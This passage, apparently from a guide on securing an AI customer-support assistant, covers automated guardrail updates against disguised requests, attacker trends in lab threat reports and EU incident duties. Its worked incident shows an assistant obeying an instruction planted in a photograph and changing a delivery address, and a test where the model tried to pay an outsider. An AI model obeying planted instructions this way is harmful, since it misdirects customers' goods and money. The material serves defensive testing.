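A threshold of 30 would be slow for a business the size of the shop. If a new kind of planted email arrived once a day, the alert would take a month to trigger, even if the detector flagged every one.

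After confirming a threat, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples, which language models expand into about 4,000 synthetic ones, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new way to disguise requests, a model infers the rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests from a stock of more than 100,000. This teaches the guardrail to recognise the disguise across ten categories of harm. If the threat is a new kind of harm, the models imitate the examples and also write harmless messages on the same topic.

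The system checks the labels, then has the current guardrail judge each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or judges inconsistently, but only some of the easy ones. On a new threat, the guardrail tends to make one kind of mistake, either missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. The first version missed 57 per cent of harmful gambling requests, for example, and wrongly flagged 67 per cent of harmless role-play requests. The difficult examples for a threat are therefore mostly harmful or mostly harmless, so the system adds more easy examples of the kind the guardrail already handles well. When the researchers left out all the easy gambling examples, the retrained guardrail's F1 score was 90.1 instead of 98.6.

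Each round trains a new guardrail on all the examples kept so far. The new version is ready to deploy if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and no more than 5 points below the previous version on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more data. If it fails for any other reason, it gets extra training. After two failures, a person takes over.

The check on earlier threats compares each version only with the one before, so a guardrail could lose 4 points in each of five rounds and still pass every time. This did not happen in practice, but a company that copies the method should also compare each new version with the best score so far.

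Ming and colleagues tested six of the threats, mostly on conversations from Sangfor's real traffic that they had kept out of training.

| Threat | F1 before any update | F1 after six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about which country owns a territory | 21.6 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 |
| Encouraging or coaching gamblers | 52.4 | 98.2 |
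| Requests disguised as role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 |

Scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same, so learning the new threats had not weakened the guardrail's other abilities. A competing system that updates itself only when a message looks unusual never updated in response to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, because both looked like ordinary text.

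Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours for people to confirm the threat and prepare the examples. Updates done by hand had taken 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, whereas staff working by hand had managed three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models that write the examples handle poorly.

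The 16 to 24 hours do not include the time before anyone discovers the threat or the release review afterwards, so a customer could be exposed to an attack for weeks. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn to catch the shop's split attacks, which are spread over several emails.

Sangfor assessed its own product. Its employees are among the authors, and the company supplied the traffic, confirmed the threats and set the score that counts as success. The test sets include harmful messages that the deployed guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, which favours the updated versions. The team has published the test sets, so others can inspect them and try them on different guardrails.

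The F1 scores also come from test sets in which about half the messages are harmful. After its update, the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless messages in the gambling test. At that rate, the shop would get about 750 false alarms a day, although ordinary customer emails should be easier to classify than the test messages.

### How attackers' habits are changing

Companies have less time to respond when attackers work faster. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. In one case, a criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed access keys for several AI services. The criminal then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

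If the first of those companies had warned the rest immediately, the last would have had about three days to prepare. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable it found, so they show what attackers can do but not how often they do it.

Guru and colleagues studied a larger group, the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study year to 56 per cent in the second. People used Claude less for phishing and more for work inside networks they had already entered, such as listing user accounts. Better detection may explain part of the increase, because Anthropic could only study attackers it had caught.

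Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. For now, the tools are easy to detect because they generate so much activity, but the agency warned that future tools may be harder to detect.

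NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In a threat model, this means the conditions (C) are changing faster than the goals (D). The shop's threat model for false refunds allows a fraudster one afternoon and up to 20 messages. If each message independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of working, a fraudster who sent 20 would have about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while an automated attacker who sent 1,000 would have about a 63 per cent chance. The shop should raise the message limit in its tests and lower the number of messages that one account can send in a day.

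Attackers do occasionally pursue new goals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts from July 2026 to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before answering, which could help someone build a copy of the model. The attackers manipulated their exchanges with the models rather than breaking into a database. A model developer should add this goal to its threat model. The shop has less reason to do so, but attackers might want its access to the model as well as its money. It should therefore watch for unexplained use of its access key.

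Much of what AI labs publish will not concern the shop. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers two political influence campaigns that used fake journalists and a fake think tank. Somebody at the shop should spend an hour a month reading the labs' reports and write down only the attacks that could reach one of the assistant's inputs.

### Events that require a retest

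A test result describes one version of the system under one threat model. The shop should repeat the relevant tests whenever either changes.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A better model overall can be weaker against one kind of attack | All regression tests, new planted emails and ordinary customer questions |
| New tool or source of text | It adds paths from inputs to actions | Attacks on every new path |
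| New permission | A mistake that was harmless may now cost money | Every attack that an outside check used to block |
| New group of users | They may write in another language or ask for different things | Ordinary questions and attacks in that language |
| New instructions, policy or guardrail | A fix for one fault can reintroduce another | All regression tests, and the false-alarm test on old emails |
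| New attack, at the shop or elsewhere | The threat model did not include it | The new attack and variations on it |
| Three months without any of these | Suppliers and attackers can change without notice | A short adaptive campaign by someone new |

Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to re-evaluate a system or which events should trigger a re-evaluation, so the three-month interval is a guess. The shop can shorten it if the scheduled tests keep finding faults.

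The effect of a new permission is the easiest to overlook, because the model itself has not changed. In the shop's final test before release, the model tried to pay an outsider in 2 of 50 cases, and the refund function blocked both payments because it pays only the original card. Customers with expired cards then complain about delays, and a manager proposes allowing refunds to new cards. If the model still follows the instructions in 4 per cent of planted emails and nothing else blocks the payments, 5 such emails a day would produce a wrongful payment about every five days.

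Kota recommends recording with each test which changes must trigger it, so that no one forgets a retest. For example, a company can put a made-up secret in a private document and check that the assistant never reveals it to someone without access. The company should repeat this check whenever it changes the model, the way the system finds documents, or the rules about who can read them.

### From an incident to a regression test

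Suppose a customer complains in the third month that their parcel went to a stranger. The logs show that an outsider emailed the shop a photograph with writing on it. The assistant treated the writing as an instruction and changed the delivery address. The guardrail checks only text, so it never examined the photograph.

Staff first turn off the assistant's ability to change addresses, which takes a few minutes and stops the losses while they investigate. They save a copy of the logs, search for other address changes that followed a photograph, and find three more customers to contact. Retraining the guardrail first would have left the fault in place for at least another day.

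Next, the testers reproduce the attack on the test copy. They send the same photograph 20 times, and the attack works 6 times (30 per cent). Because it fails 70 per cent of the time even without a fix, a single failure after the repair would be very weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had no effect, nine failures in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time (0.7^9), so they decide to run each version of the attack at least nine times.

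The guardrail could pass a test with only the original photograph because it had learned to recognise that picture. So the testers add 15 variations in different wordings and languages, and harmless photographs that also contain writing, such as receipts and parcel labels. They run the whole set on the faulty version first, as a positive control. The shop then records the test, using most of the entries that Kota suggests.

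| Entry | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Starting state | An open order with a delivery address and a case that accepts photographs |
| Attacker and access | An outsider with an email account |
| Trigger | A photograph that contains a planted instruction |
| Expected behaviour | The address stays the same, and the customer still gets an answer |
| Proof of failure | A script finds a changed address in the order database |
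| Severity | High, because the attack works on any open order |
| Versions | The model, instructions, guardrail and tools in use on the day of the incident |
| Person responsible | The engineer in charge of the inbox |
| Rerun after | Any change to the model, the guardrail, attachments or address changes |

The incident also changes the threat model for planted instructions. The success criteria, s, covered money and customer data, so the testers add goods sent to an address the customer did not choose. They also add parcel theft to D and photographs to C. Then they test the other paths on the map of inputs and actions that begin with a photograph, since the same fault might let an outsider save a false note or obtain an address. The shop turns address changes back on only when the fix has passed all these tests.

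Over time the shop will collect hundreds of regression tests. It should report their results separately from those of new attacks. If 500 old attacks all failed and 5 of 20 new ones succeeded, the combined attack success rate would be about 1 per cent, even though a quarter of the new attacks worked.

### Monitoring and incident duties in the European Union

The shop may also have to report an incident to others. The EU's AI Act sets different duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment or credit scoring.

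Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

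An ordinary customer support assistant is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop would not have these duties even after those dates. But data-protection law in the EU and the UK already applies. If the assistant leaks a customer's address, the shop has 72 hours from discovering the leak to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Staff should therefore record when they first learned of each incident as well as when it happened. They should also report incidents to the model's supplier, which may not otherwise hear of a fault that affects its other customers.

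### Why developers cannot patch released weights

Developers can monitor and repair a model this way only while they control access to it. When people use a closed model through its developer's servers, the developer can examine suspicious requests, ban accounts and add a filter for everyone on the same day.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see requests or ban accounts. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep and share the old one. One participant in the workshops held for Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "impossible to retract".

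If the shop runs an open-weight model, it can still repair its own assistant by changing the permissions, the guardrail or the model. Open weights also help with regression testing because they stay the same until the shop replaces them, whereas the supplier of a closed model may update or withdraw it. But criminals can keep practising attacks on their own copies, unseen, for as long as the shop uses that model.

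A developer that releases its model's weights cannot undo the release, so it needs stronger evidence beforehand than a company that can withdraw its model. The cost ratio L in the release rule is therefore larger. The developer should also test the weights without any outside filters and after an attacker has tried to remove the safeguards, because some users will run them that way.
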